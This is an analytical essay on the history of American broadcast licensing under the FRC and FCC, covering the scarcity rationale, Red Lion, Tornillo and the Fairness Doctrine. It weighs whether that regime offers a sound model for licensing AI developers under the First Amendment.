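# Radio licensing under the FRC and FCC as an analogy for licensing AI developers

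## How American radio came to be licensed

The United States has licensed broadcasters in the "public interest" since 1927, first through the Federal Radio Commission (FRC) and since 1934 through its successor, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). A license here means government permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, usually with conditions and for a limited time.

The history bears on AI because Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 to have AI licensed. When a senator demanded specific reforms, Altman first proposed a federal agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Another senator, Mazie Hirono, asked whether the witnesses had in mind "an FCC kind of a system". Nobody took up the suggestion (the cognitive scientist Gary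 Marcus preferred the way the government approves drugs), and Fortune (2025) described Altman's 2025 testimony as "worlds away" from his earlier request. Hirono's question was still a fair one, because Congress set up an agency to license radio while the medium was young, passing the statute little more than six years after the first regular broadcasts.

### Interference

When two stations in neighboring cities both transmit at 700 kilocycles (now called kilohertz), a listener halfway between them hears both at once and in practice can't follow either. In the 1920s this interference usually included a steady whistle, because transmitters could not hold their frequency exactly and two slightly different frequencies combine into an audible tone. Either station can end the interference by changing its frequency, hours, power or location, but each would prefer that the other make the change.

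In *American Bond & Mortgage Co. v. United States*, a 1929 opinion available on vLex, a federal court put the smallest practical gap between stations at 10 kilocycles, which left only 96 channels in the part of the spectrum (the range of radio frequencies) then open to broadcasting. Distant stations could in principle share a channel, but a signal can cause interference well beyond the area where it provides useful service. The court estimated that a 5,000-watt station gave good service out to about 100 miles and fair service to rural listeners out to about 1,000, but interfered with another station 3,000 miles away. If those distances are treated as the radii of circles, the station caused interference over nine times the area in which it gave even fair service. Any scheme for dividing up the spectrum, whether by license or by property right, had to account for interference reaching so much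 farther than service.

### The 1912 Act and the breakdown of 1926

Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 four months after the *Titanic* sank, with ships and telegraphy in mind. The Act made it a misdemeanor to transmit without a license from the secretary of commerce, but stated no grounds on which the secretary could refuse one. *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1990) compares the license to free admission to a club whose members could all use the whole band.

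That was harmless until broadcasting arrived. Hazlett reports 28 broadcasting stations at the end of 1921 and 576 a year later. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, had put almost all of them on a single frequency, so they had to take turns. When the frequency filled up, Hoover began turning applicants away.

The first license refusal to reach the courts concerned Intercity Radio, a telegraph company that had carried messages between New York and other cities since January 1920. Its license expired in November 1921, and Hoover would not renew it because, according to Bethel University's *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc*, he could find no wavelength (we would now say frequency) for the company. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923), the court of appeals in Washington held that he had to license anyone who met the statutory requirements, but could choose the wavelength and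 hours.

Hoover used this remaining power extensively. In 1923 he spread the stations over about 70 channels and gave the larger stations the clearer ones. As those channels filled, he made stations share hours and deliberately processed new applications slowly, and from late 1925 he stopped granting licenses despite the court's ruling. A newcomer could still buy a station and take over its frequency, as the *Chicago Tribune* had done in 1924 for $50,000. The Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free license instead, and in January 1926 the Commerce Department replied that every frequency was taken. Morris Ernst of the American Civil Liberties Union told Congress that the federation would have had to pay $250,000 on the market.

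The arrangement lasted until the Zenith Radio Corporation defied it. Zenith had permission to run its Chicago station, WJAZ, for two hours a week. In January 1926 it moved the station to a frequency set aside for Canada, and the government took it to court. The government's case had some basis in the 1912 Act. The passage reproduced in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, provides that a license shall state the authorized wavelengths "for the prevention of interference", as well as the hours. But in April the judge ruled that the secretary had no discretion to impose such limits, which contradicted the Intercity decision. Instead of appealing, Hoover asked the acting attorney general, William Donovan, for an opinion, and on July 8 Donovan sided with Zenith.

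From that day the secretary had to license everyone and could not tell anyone what frequency, hours or power to use. In Hazlett's table, the number of stations stayed between roughly 525 and 600 from early 1923 to the summer of 1924, and had reached 732 by the spring of 1927. Hazlett quotes a magazine report from December 1926 that about 75 new stations had appeared since July and about as many older ones had changed frequency.

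### The Acts of 1927 and 1934

Congress first passed a stopgap, a joint resolution of December 8, 1926 that shortened license periods and required licensees to waive any claim to own a wavelength. The Radio Act followed on February 23, 1927. Its first section, as codified in the U.S. Code, again required a license to transmit, but the license now rested on a different kind of authority.

Five commissioners, one from each region of the country, could set a station's frequency, power and hours. They could grant licenses for up to three years, and the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* gives the test they had to apply to every grant and every renewal: whether "public interest, convenience, or necessity would be served". The statute did not define those words. Applicants had to sign away any claim to the frequency itself. The commission had to refuse a license to anyone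 whom a federal court had finally found guilty of monopolizing radio, and another section denied it any power of censorship. (How a regulator can judge a station's service to the public without judging its programs is a problem that the Act left open.)

Congress meant the FRC to do its main work in a year and then hand most of its powers to the secretary of commerce, but it extended the commission's term in 1928 and made it indefinite in December 1929. At first, the court of appeals could hear new evidence and replace the commission's decision with its own. After the Supreme Court objected in 1930 that this made the judges a second regulator, Congress limited them to questions of law and required them to accept the commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. The Federal Judicial Center cites a radio expert who in 1938 called the chance of a successful appeal "infinitesimal";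 the court had set aside the commission's findings once in seven years.

The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the FRC with the FCC, which also regulated telephone and telegraph companies. Very little changed for broadcasters. The public-interest standard, the short licenses and the narrow appeals carried over.

### Who gained and who lost

The FRC first returned stations to the frequencies the Commerce Department had assigned them before the breakdown. In April 1927 it declined to widen the broadcast band, citing the inconvenience to listeners, who would have needed new receivers to hear the added channels. The FRC could then reduce interference only by cutting the number of stations or their hours on the air.

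On May 25, 1928, the commission sent General Order 32 to 164 of the 600-odd stations then operating. It told them that it had read their applications and had not found that renewing their licenses would serve the public interest. Each station had until a hearing on July 9 to make "an affirmative showing" that it would, so the burden of proof lay on the station, under a standard that nobody had defined. By late July, 36 stations had lost their licenses because they offered no defense. In the end 62 disappeared, most of them small and short of money, and many of the survivors had to accept lower power or a worse frequency.

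General Order 40 reassigned frequencies, power and hours for nearly all the other stations that November, because Congress had demanded earlier in the year that the commission divide service equally among the five regions. The most valuable assignments were the clear channels, on which only one powerful station broadcast at night. Of the 24 clear-channel stations the commission created, 21 went to affiliates of the national networks. Educational stations typically had to share a frequency with a commercial station and broadcast only by day, when few working adults could listen.

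The commissioners preferred applicants with better equipment, more money, trained staff and a continuous schedule. Each preference is defensible when channels are few, but together they favored established commercial broadcasters, whether or not the commissioners were hostile to small stations.

Some individual cases are less clear-cut. The Chicago Federation of Labor did get its station, WCFL, on the air in 1926. After the reallocation it asked for a change to its license, which the commission refused, according to the case record on Leagle. The American Bond and Mortgage Company, which owned one of the few well-financed stations among the 62, argued that the commission had destroyed its property without compensation, and lost. General Electric was a major operator, yet the commission refused to renew the license of its 50-kilowatt station WGY without limits on its hours. The company won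 its appeal to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *General Electric Co. v. Federal Radio Commission* (1929), before Congress cut back the court's powers.

### The dispute over "chaos"

The standard account is that unregulated private broadcasters produced chaos and Congress had to step in. The Supreme Court later adopted this account, and even the economist Ronald Coase, who thought Congress had chosen the wrong remedy, attributed the choice to an honest mistake.

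Hazlett thinks there was no mistake. He argues that radio already had working property rights before July 1926. The Commerce Department protected the first station to use a frequency, and its solicitor told the Senate that it treated the buyer of a station as "stepping into the shoes of the licensee". Two Washington stations that shared a wavelength agreed on their own timetable, and one eventually bought the other's hours. Interference became severe only after a court and the acting attorney general took away the department's power to protect anyone. If he is right, the breakdown shows what happens when the government licenses every applicant but enforces no boundaries between them, rather than what happens in a free market.

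His best evidence is *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*. In September 1926 a rival station moved to a frequency next to that of WGN, the *Tribune*'s station in Chicago. The *Tribune* sued in a state court and asked for a gap of 50 kilocycles between stations within 100 miles of each other. The rival said that 40 was enough and blamed any remaining interference on cheap receivers. The judge, Francis Wilson, had no radio law to apply, so he borrowed from the law of trade names and water rights. He reasoned that a station that had spent money and time building an audience on a wavelength had acquired something a court could protect, and that "priority of time creates a superiority in right". On November 17 he kept in place a temporary order that held the rival 50 kilocycles away. The trade magazine Radio Broadcast welcomed the ruling as legal recognition of priority. Three weeks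 later Congress required every licensee to waive such claims.

Hazlett reads that sequence as a bargain. Large broadcasters wanted to keep newcomers out, but ownership by first use would have let newcomers claim unoccupied frequencies. Politicians wanted influence over a powerful medium. The dates support his reading. The National Association of Broadcasters proposed a public-interest test, with "due consideration" for existing stations, at a conference in November 1925 that also voted against widening the band. By Hazlett's account interference was not a problem then, and the broadcasters can hardly have been reacting to a breakdown that came eight months later. In Reason (2024), Hazlett also blames the commission for holding back FM radio for decades and cellular telephones until the 1980s.

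Hazlett is less convincing on what the courts would have done next. *Oak Leaves* was a temporary order from one county judge about two stations in one city, and he concedes that it could not settle the question nationally. A signal that interferes with others 3,000 miles away crosses many states, whose courts might have ranked the same stations differently. The rights he describes also did not arise from first use alone, since Hoover gave the best channels to the biggest stations in 1923.

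Jackson (2023), in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, objects on engineering grounds that people who imagine a spectrum market in the 1920s have today's spectrum in mind. Signals on the frequencies then in use travel very differently from signals on most of those in use now, and the equipment was crude. He concludes that property rights would have brought more service to cities, a substantial loss of service in the countryside, and a worse result for listeners overall. This is a narrower claim than that property rights could not have worked. The figures for the 5,000-watt station suggest a plausible mechanism. Distant farmers could hear a station at night only if its frequency stayed quiet over a large part of the continent. An owner free to sell would probably have made more money by letting a dozen cities reuse the frequency, and the farmers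 would then have heard only the whistle of interfering stations.

In *Radio Regulation Revisited*, Moss and Fein (2003) accept much of Hazlett's history but dispute his account of legislators' motives. They find that legislators worried, at almost every stage, that a few owners would control the strongest means of persuasion yet invented. A market might have cured interference but made that danger worse. The fear was probably sincere, but licensing did little to address it. According to the Federal Judicial Center, stations of the national networks used 97% of the country's nighttime broadcasting power at the end of 1938, and NBC and CBS controlled more than 85%.

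Any lesson these accounts hold for the early regulation of another technology is an inference. If Hazlett is right, the urgent task is to define what each party may do to others and to keep enforcing those rules. A crisis that begins when enforcement stops is then poor evidence for discretionary licensing, and it matters a good deal who was asking for the discretion beforehand. If Jackson is right, the best regime depends on what the equipment of the day can do. That is a reason not to adopt a market design that only later engineering made attractive, and equally a reason not to keep the first regime once the engineering has changed. Hazlett, writing in 1990, found the 1927 regime essentially intact. If the fear is the one Moss and Fein describe, an efficient market would not relieve it. Judging by the FRC, neither would giving the license to the applicant with the most money and the best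 transmitter.

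## Scarcity as the legal ground for licensing speakers

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech or of the press. A law that made newspapers apply for renewable government licenses would plainly violate it, yet broadcasters have needed such licenses since 1927. Lawyers reconcile the two with an argument known as the scarcity rationale, which runs roughly as follows:

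1. Radio stations interfere with one another.
2. There are therefore fewer usable frequencies than people who want to broadcast.
3. So the government must choose among the applicants.
4. The frequencies are a public resource that a licensee only borrows, so the government may attach conditions to their use.
5. Refusing a broadcaster a license, or granting one on conditions, therefore does not violate the First Amendment in the way that licensing a newspaper would.

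Most of the dispute is about whether a shortage of frequencies really means that the government has to pick the broadcasters.

### NBC and the network contracts

Of the country's 660 commercial stations, 341 were affiliated with a national network at the end of 1938. NBC and CBS usually barred their affiliates from carrying any other network's programs. In the fall of 1939, the smaller Mutual network held exclusive rights to the World Series and offered the games to stations everywhere, including NBC and CBS affiliates in towns with no other station. NBC and CBS invoked their contracts, and thousands of people could not hear the games.

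In 1941 the FCC announced that it would refuse a license to any station with a contract of this kind. Its rules also barred affiliations longer than two years and clauses that kept other local stations from airing a program the network's affiliate had turned down. The statute gave the commission no explicit power over network contracts, so it used its licensing power over the stations that the networks needed. NBC and CBS sued.

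The networks lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). Justice Felix Frankfurter started from the "fixed natural limitation" on the number of stations that can operate without interference. The networks wanted the FCC to act only as a traffic officer, but Frankfurter answered that Congress had also given it "the burden of determining the composition of that traffic". He reasoned that if two applicants for one frequency both had the money and the technical skill, the commission could not choose between them without comparing the service each would provide. He also imagined a town with room for only two stations, where one owner obtains both licenses and broadcasts the same service on both. The stations would not interfere with each other, but the town would get one service instead of two.

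Frankfurter dealt with the First Amendment in about a page. He reasoned that radio is not available to everyone who wants it, so the government has to refuse some applicants, and if a refusal on public-interest grounds abridged free speech, every rejected applicant would have a constitutional claim. His one limit was that Congress had not authorized the FCC to choose applicants by their "political, economic or social views", and he said a case in which it did so would be "wholly different". He didn't explain how an applicant could prove that the FCC had done this under a standard as loose as the public interest.

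Justice Frank Murphy dissented. He accepted that the government had to ration frequencies, but he thought the FCC was using its power over individual stations to remake an industry that Congress had never put under the agency's control.

The historian Richard John (2025) reads the case as a ruling about media concentration. The FCC's chairman, James Lawrence Fly, wanted local stations to be able to choose among networks and ordered NBC to sell its second network, which became the American Broadcasting Company (ABC). The decision is fairly modest on its facts, since the rules left stations freer to pick their own programs without prescribing what any of them broadcast, but Frankfurter's phrase about the composition of traffic covers much more than those rules.

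### Red Lion and the right of reply

The next big case did concern particular words on the air. On November 27, 1964, WGCB, a Pennsylvania station owned by the Red Lion Broadcasting Company, carried a 15-minute talk by the preacher Billy James Hargis. Hargis attacked Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges and that Cook had then worked for a communist-affiliated publication. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ordered the station to give him the time whether or not he paid. It relied on the Fairness Doctrine, its policy that broadcasters must cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views.

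In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order without a dissent, along with general rules on personal attacks and political editorials that the FCC had written in the meantime. Justice Byron White reasoned that if 100 people want licenses and there are 10 frequencies, all of them may have the same right to a license, but only 10 can get one. Those 10 have no better constitutional claim than the other 90. Since the government could have made them all take turns, it could take the milder step of making a licensee give some time to a person attacked on its station. White described the licensee as a "proxy or fiduciary" for its community, and held that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters.

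The broadcasters objected that the shortage was over. White's figures showed that, in the 100 largest television markets, commercial stations or applicants had claimed all 264 channels in the older VHF band, but 84 of the 297 channels in the newer UHF band were still free. He answered that established stations owed their audiences and network ties partly to the government, which had picked them before the new channels opened. Unlike the argument about 100 people and 10 frequencies, this one would still apply if engineers added enough channels to end the shortage.

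White did not decide whether the FCC could forbid a program or let an official view dominate the air, which he thought would raise more serious First Amendment problems. He also left open whether economic scarcity, meaning a market too small to support many stations, could justify the same duties. The broadcasters warned that stations would avoid controversy so they would not owe anyone free time. White called this "at best speculative" but said the Court could reconsider if it proved true.

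### The same duty for a newspaper

In September 1972 the *Miami Herald* ran two editorials against Pat Tornillo, the head of a teachers' organization and a candidate for the Florida legislature. The paper refused to print his replies. Tornillo sued under a 1913 Florida statute that entitled a candidate attacked in a newspaper to a free reply, as prominent as the attack and no longer. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck the statute down in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), without citing *Red Lion*, in which it had recently upheld very nearly the same duty for radio.

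The justices' decision did not depend on newspapers being plentiful. Chief Justice Warren Burger spent several pages on the argument that the press had become a monopoly, including an estimate that only 4% of large cities still had effective competition and the claim that starting a new paper had become almost impossible. He concluded that, however valid these arguments were, the government could not compel editors to print what they would rather leave out. He also accepted the prediction, which White had called speculative five years earlier, that an editor who must give space to everyone the paper criticizes may criticize fewer people. White himself concurred, on the ground that a newspaper is not a public utility.

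Even severe private concentration was therefore not enough to justify regulation. The difference between the two cases must lie in the physical limit on frequencies and the government's role in allocating them. Many American cities by then had one daily newspaper and several radio stations, so the outlet protected from such regulation was the one with fewer local competitors.

### Coase's objection

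Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that a shortage of frequencies did not mean the government had to choose who used them. Almost every resource is scarce, he pointed out. Some mechanism has to choose among the claimants, but in the American economy that mechanism is normally price, so no official has to compare their merits. A Hoover Institution review of Hazlett's book *The Political Spectrum* summarizes Coase's answer to Frankfurter's question about the two qualified applicants as selling the frequency to the highest bidder.

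Interference between stations does not justify licensing speakers. Two farmers who plant the same field also ruin each other's crops, and the usual remedy is to let one of them own the field. A government that sold frequencies would still have to define what the buyer gets (a band, an area, a maximum power), and courts would have to settle boundary disputes, but neither task requires judging what the buyer will broadcast.

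Leo Herzel proposed auctioning spectrum in 1951, but Congress did not give the FCC authority to hold auctions until 1993, according to Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (1995). Three decades of auctions have since shown that spectrum can be allocated without comparing applicants' merits.

The best reply to Coase is that selling frequencies to the highest bidder determines who gets them but not what service the public receives. In Frankfurter's town with two stations, the highest bidder for the second license may well be the owner of the first, because a monopoly is usually worth more than two competing stations together. An auction with no other rules would then produce the outcome he feared. But a cap on how many stations one person may own would prevent this without any review of programs. The reply therefore supports ownership limits, and probably the 1941 network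 rules, much more strongly than it supports a duty to broadcast Fred Cook.

Another reply, building on White's point about past favors, is that stations received their frequencies free and owe something in return. Many later owners, though, bought their stations from earlier owners at a market price, as the *Chicago Tribune* did in 1924. They bought them with the conditions attached and presumably paid less as a result. But there are also limits on what the government can demand in return for a benefit. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters of California* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Congress's ban on editorials by public stations that took certain federal grants, even though the stations were using public money as well as public frequencies.

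In a well-known footnote to the same opinion, the Court acknowledged critics who thought cable and satellite television had made the scarcity rationale obsolete, but said it would not reconsider the rationale without some signal from Congress or the FCC that technology had changed enough. The FCC abandoned the Fairness Doctrine three years later. The Court has not overruled either precedent, as ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, acknowledged in its December 2025 *Comments to the FCC Regarding Empowering Local Broadcast TV Stations*. ITIF wants both cases overruled. It argues, as Coase did, that spectrum can be scarce and need coordination without officials having to regulate content, and adds that the internet has removed whatever practical need there was for such regulation.

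In a 2026 notice, the FCC again relied on *Red Lion* and described the spectrum as a finite public resource. Inserra (2026), in *The FCC's Public Interest Notice Is a House of Cards*, accepts that description but considers it irrelevant. He gives the example of Stephen Colbert, whose interview with a Senate candidate did not air on CBS because of concern over the rule that rival candidates get equal time. Colbert put it on YouTube, where it drew over 5.3 million views in less than 48 hours, about double his average television audience. Frequencies are still limited, but a speaker can now reach a large audience without one. For now, the *NBC* and *Red Lion* decisions bind the lower courts.

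### Scarcity and AI

None of these opinions is about AI, so applying them to it is a matter of inference. Radio interference, at least, has no counterpart in AI. Two companies can run language models in the same building without making either model worse. Downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (or weights) are public, doesn't affect any other copy. A million people can use the same model at once if they have the hardware, which they could not do with a radio frequency such as 700 kilocycles.

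The closest AI equivalent to jamming is probably volume, since cheap machine-written text could bury what people write. In *Red Lion*, White compared broadcasting to trucks with loudspeakers, whose noise and hours a city may restrict. That comparison doesn't support licensing AI developers, because a noise limit applies to whoever is driving the truck and gives the city no reason to decide who may own one.

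Chips and electricity are scarce in a more literal sense. A chip that is training one model can't train another at the same time, and a data center may need more power than the local grid can spare. This is the ordinary scarcity that Coase described. Developers pay for chips and power, suppliers respond by building more, and no commission has to stop two buyers from using the same chip. Newspapers faced a similar constraint. In *Tornillo*, Burger quoted a law review on the limited space for news, which depended partly on the supply of newsprint, and treated that limit as a reason why a compulsory reply burdened the paper.

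That leaves the cost of training a frontier model, which few companies can afford. This is a shortage of money, the kind that White set aside and that did not help Tornillo. Under these precedents it is a poor reason for licensing speakers, though it may be a good reason for antitrust enforcement or public funding. The scarcity rationale would fit better where the government itself hands out something scarce, such as time on a public supercomputer, because officials must then choose among applicants. Even so, any conditions would apply only to developers who wanted the computer time, and the 1984 decision suggests that the government could not impose whatever conditions it liked.

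### Public knowledge as a public asset

If AI lacks a scarce public resource, Congress might try to declare one, as Bob Topper proposes in *Why we need a Federal Artificial Intelligence Commission* (2026). Topper, a retired engineer who writes opinion essays, notes that Congress made the electromagnetic spectrum an asset of the people even though nobody can physically own it, and he wants Congress to do the same for knowledge in the public domain. A new commission would act as trustee of that knowledge and require AI systems trained on it to be truthful and obey the law. In a follow-up essay in June 2026, Topper adds that the public should be paid for the use of its asset, and he discusses Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in stock.

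Topper is right that the public character of the airwaves was a legal choice, and that Congress could make similar choices. But the statute doesn't go as far as he suggests. It asserts federal control over radio channels and allows "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof", without stating that the public owns them. He is also right that AI developers profit from knowledge they did not create. That is a respectable argument for taxing them, which Congress could do without requiring them to hold a license.

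The proposal fails as a ground for licensing because public domain works are not scarce in the way frequencies are. A station that takes a frequency prevents others in range from using it, but a developer can train a model on Darwin without depriving anyone else of his work. A trustee would therefore have nothing to ration and no reason to choose among applicants. Anyone may already use a public domain work without asking, and requiring a permit on the public's behalf would take away some of that freedom. The claim also would not cover the copyrighted works that make up much of what developers train on. Topper avoids this problem by stretching the public domain to cover essentially everything humanity has ever learned.

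Under the stretched version, using the common stock would make a speaker answerable to a federal commission for telling the truth. Congress could then license the press, because historians, newspapers and encyclopedias draw on the same stock. Even *Red Lion*, where the shortage was real, concerned only a duty to give others some airtime, and White expressly left undecided the question of government censorship of programs.

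### Licensing for danger

Licensing AI does not depend on scarcity, however. The government certifies aircraft and approves drugs because unsafe ones can kill people, and it would do so even if neither were scarce. Altman's 2023 proposal to license AI above a capability threshold was also based on safety.

A license justified by danger works differently from a radio license. The FRC had to compare applicants, because giving a frequency to one meant refusing it to another. A safety regulator can approve everyone who meets the standard, and must base any refusal on the product's hazard. License conditions should also concern that hazard. An AI agency would be using powers that radio regulators could justify only by the shortage of frequencies if it turned down a safe model because a competitor would serve the public better, or told a developer which opinions its chatbot must present.

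Without the scarcity argument, AI licensing does not qualify for the more lenient First Amendment review that broadcast licensing receives. This matters only if models or their outputs count as protected speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train and run models, which people write, read and discuss, but probably not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. Their main precedent is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a researcher who needed a license to publish his encryption program. The courts that sided with him protected source code that programmers can read, and an appeals court did not extend this protection to the version that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text that a person creates with a model, partly because listeners have a right to receive it, but not to grant speech rights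 to the model itself.

The distinction between a model's weights and its outputs may be weaker than its proponents hope. A printing press is not speech either, but licensing presses would still be the classic violation of press freedom. If people speak and listen through a model, a rule that keeps it off the market restricts them too.

If release is protected, Mark and Scher regard a licensing scheme as a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterward. Courts can accept such a scheme if it sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, allows judicial review, and puts the burden on the government to justify each refusal. A scheme that ignores content and regulates only the time, place and manner of speech does not need these safeguards, but it must be substantially related to an important government interest. One that depends on content must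 be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard few laws meet. A test of whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon depends on the content of its answers, so it might well face that stricter standard. Mark and Scher think it could pass, relying on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training in law and conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent.

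Mark and Scher favor restricting dangerous models, and their forecast is perhaps a little optimistic. The regulation they describe requires developers to demonstrate safety before release, as drug companies must, but the safeguards they list put the burden of proof on the government. The two are compatible only if a court decides that releasing a model is not protected speech, or that the safety tests do not depend on content. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech or on the output of language models.

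The radio regime would do badly against the same safeguards. General Order 32, for example, had no clear standard and put the burden on the speaker. Courts tolerated such rules because frequencies were scarce. If a court treated the release of a model as speech, it would probably strike down an AI statute that copied the words "public interest, convenience, or necessity."

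## The public-interest standard and the power to refuse renewal

The radio statute gives the commission no power of censorship but requires it to find that each renewal would serve the public interest. A regulator can obey both provisions and still change what stations broadcast, without banning any program. Suppose a station is worth $100 million and its owner thinks that one controversial program raises the risk of losing the license by one percentage point. The program then costs the owner $1 million in expected value, and if it earns less than that, a sensible owner would drop it.

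The number of refusals is a poor measure of the commission's influence over stations. An outright refusal is the easiest use of this power to check, because the commission must issue an order that the station can appeal. If a station gives in to a threat, there is no order to appeal. An inquiry can deter a station even when the station wins, since the legal fees may exceed the value of the program. Brotman (2017), in *Revisiting the broadcast public interest standard in communications law and regulation*, notes that the FCC has granted renewals with few exceptions. This could be because the agency left programs alone or because licensees were afraid to displease it.

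### Refusals in the FRC years

John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor who grew rich selling goat-gland implants as a virility treatment, ran the radio station KFKB. On the air, he read letters from listeners he had never examined and prescribed medicines by number. The druggists who sold the medicines paid him a share. The FRC refused to renew the station's license in 1930. Brinkley called this censorship, but the court of appeals in Washington disagreed in 1931. It reasoned that the commission had only weighed the station's past conduct and had not inspected any program before it aired. According to Brotman, the court also held that a station should not be a "mere adjunct of a particular business".

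The court's reasoning applies to much more than Brinkley's prescriptions, which few people would defend. If censorship means only inspecting programs before they air, the commission may refuse to renew a license over any program it dislikes, as long as it acts after the broadcast.

In the next case, the FRC refused to renew the license of KGEF, a Los Angeles church station that Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister, used to attack city officials, judges, Catholics and Jews. Some of his charges of corruption were true. The same court upheld the refusal in 1932, accepting findings that the broadcasts had "offended the religious susceptibilities of thousands" and "inspired political distrust and civic discord". A year earlier, in *Near v. Minnesota*, the Supreme Court had stopped Minnesota from shutting down a newspaper that made similar attacks on local officials and Jews. People the paper had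 libeled could still sue, but the state could not ban future issues.

A station could also lose its license without having done anything wrong. WJKS, of Gary, Indiana, applied for the frequency that WIBO and WPCC shared in Chicago. A mortgage company owned WIBO, and a church owned WPCC. The FRC's examiner advised against the change, but the commission gave WJKS the frequency and terminated both Chicago licenses. The historian Paul Matzko, writing for the Cato Institute, presents this as an attack on immigrants. He describes WIBO as Polish and WPCC as German, and says they lost to WJKS because its programs were in English and taught American ideals.

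In *Federal Radio Commission v. Nelson Bros. Bond & Mortgage Co* (1933), Chief Justice Hughes relied on the statute's command to divide radio facilities fairly among the states. Illinois had more than its quota and Indiana had less. The text of the opinion in NAB Reports, the broadcasters' trade bulletin, also cites the special radio needs of Gary, and the commission's findings had praised the Gary station, WJKS, for serving the foreign-born workers of the steel district. The case established that a licensee had no secure claim to renewal, even after good service, if the commission thought another applicant's claim better.

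Matzko's argument is stronger in the case of the *Kansas City American*, a Black-owned newspaper that applied for a station in 1930. The agency turned it down because the station would not serve the "general population", a reading of the public interest that disqualified a station for being aimed at a minority.

### WLBT

Three decades later, viewers in Jackson, Mississippi, used the same standard against WLBT, a segregationist station. About 45% of the people in its main service area were Black. The station aired arguments for segregation and kept opposing arguments off the air. In 1955, when an NAACP lawyer appeared on a network program, it cut the broadcast and displayed a sign blaming cable trouble.

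In 1964, the United Church of Christ and two Black residents of the state asked the FCC to refuse to renew the station's license. Volunteers had monitored a week of its programs. The commission would not let the church or the residents take part as parties, because at the time only a business rival or a station suffering interference had a recognized right to object. The commission acknowledged serious complaints about the station but renewed its license for one year, on condition that the station improve.

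The court of appeals reversed that decision in 1966. Warren Burger, then an appeals judge, wrote that the people who watch a station have an obvious stake in its license, and that the commission could not protect their interest without hearing from them. The FCC held a hearing, put the burden of proof on the viewers and renewed the license again. In 1969 Burger found the record beyond repair, canceled the renewal and told the commission to invite new applicants. A nonprofit group with Black and white board members took over the station in 1971 and appointed a Black general manager the next year.

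WLBT is the strongest example in favor of the public-interest standard. A competitor could not have just opened another station, because Jackson had few channels, and an auction might well have left the same owner in place. The standard's vagueness was not a drawback here, because no existing rule covered everything WLBT was doing. But the FCC resisted this use of its own standard throughout. The license changed hands because outsiders gained the right to object and judges overruled the agency twice. Courts had deferred to regulators much more in the Brinkley and Shuler cases.

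### The Fairness Doctrine

Part of the case against WLBT rested on the Fairness Doctrine, which the FCC had stated in 1949. The doctrine required stations to cover controversial issues and to air contrasting views on them, but not to give each view equal time. A station could choose the speakers and the format, and could air the other side in a different program.

A dissatisfied listener complained first to the station and then to the FCC, naming the broadcast and the issue and explaining why the station's overall coverage seemed one-sided. If the complaint looked substantial, the commission asked the station to respond, then decided whether it had acted reasonably and in good faith. Under a 1963 ruling, a station that had sold time to one side might have to give the other side free time if that side could not pay.

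Stations usually won these disputes, but winning took time and money. In the early 1970s KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, backed a local bond issue in an editorial, and a viewer complained. The station prevailed after 21 months, having spent about 480 hours of its managers' time and $20,000 on the case. A manager who had been through such a case would presumably be more reluctant to air another editorial.

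The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Camelot and misuse of the public interest* retells a 1975 account by Fred Friendly, a former head of CBS News, of how political operatives used demands for reply time against right-wing broadcasters. In 1963 the Kennedy administration wanted the Senate to ratify a nuclear test-ban treaty that right-wing radio commentators opposed. Its strategists monitored the stations and prompted supporters of the treaty to demand time to reply. The White House and the Democratic National Committee then extended the method to other subjects and obtained more than 500 replies. For the 1964 election the committee raised an estimated $200,000, and the operation produced some 1,700 free broadcasts. One consultant said the aim was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue.

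Political operatives have reason to exaggerate their success, so the campaign's effect on the treaty or the election is uncertain, but its intention is much better documented. The method required no misconduct by the FCC, since private complainants could impose the costs and the commission only had to process their letters. Fred Cook's complaint, which led to *Red Lion*, grew out of this campaign, though the justices did not know it. Matzko also cites Dan Smoot, a broadcaster who accused President Lyndon Johnson of exploiting the Gulf of Tonkin incident for votes, and whose stations then had to air the administration's reply for free.

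The FCC refused licenses over fairness much less often. It refused one to WXUR, a Pennsylvania station controlled by the preacher Carl McIntire, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 1972. The only ground both judges in the majority accepted was that the owner had deceived the commission about the programs it planned.

The FCC turned against the fairness doctrine in a 1985 report, which concluded that the doctrine discouraged the coverage it was meant to promote. Much of the evidence came from broadcasters, who had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The commission kept enforcing the rule because it was unsure whether Congress had written it into the statute. An appeals court held in 1986 that Congress had not. Congress then passed a bill to make the doctrine law, but President Ronald Reagan vetoed it in June 1987.

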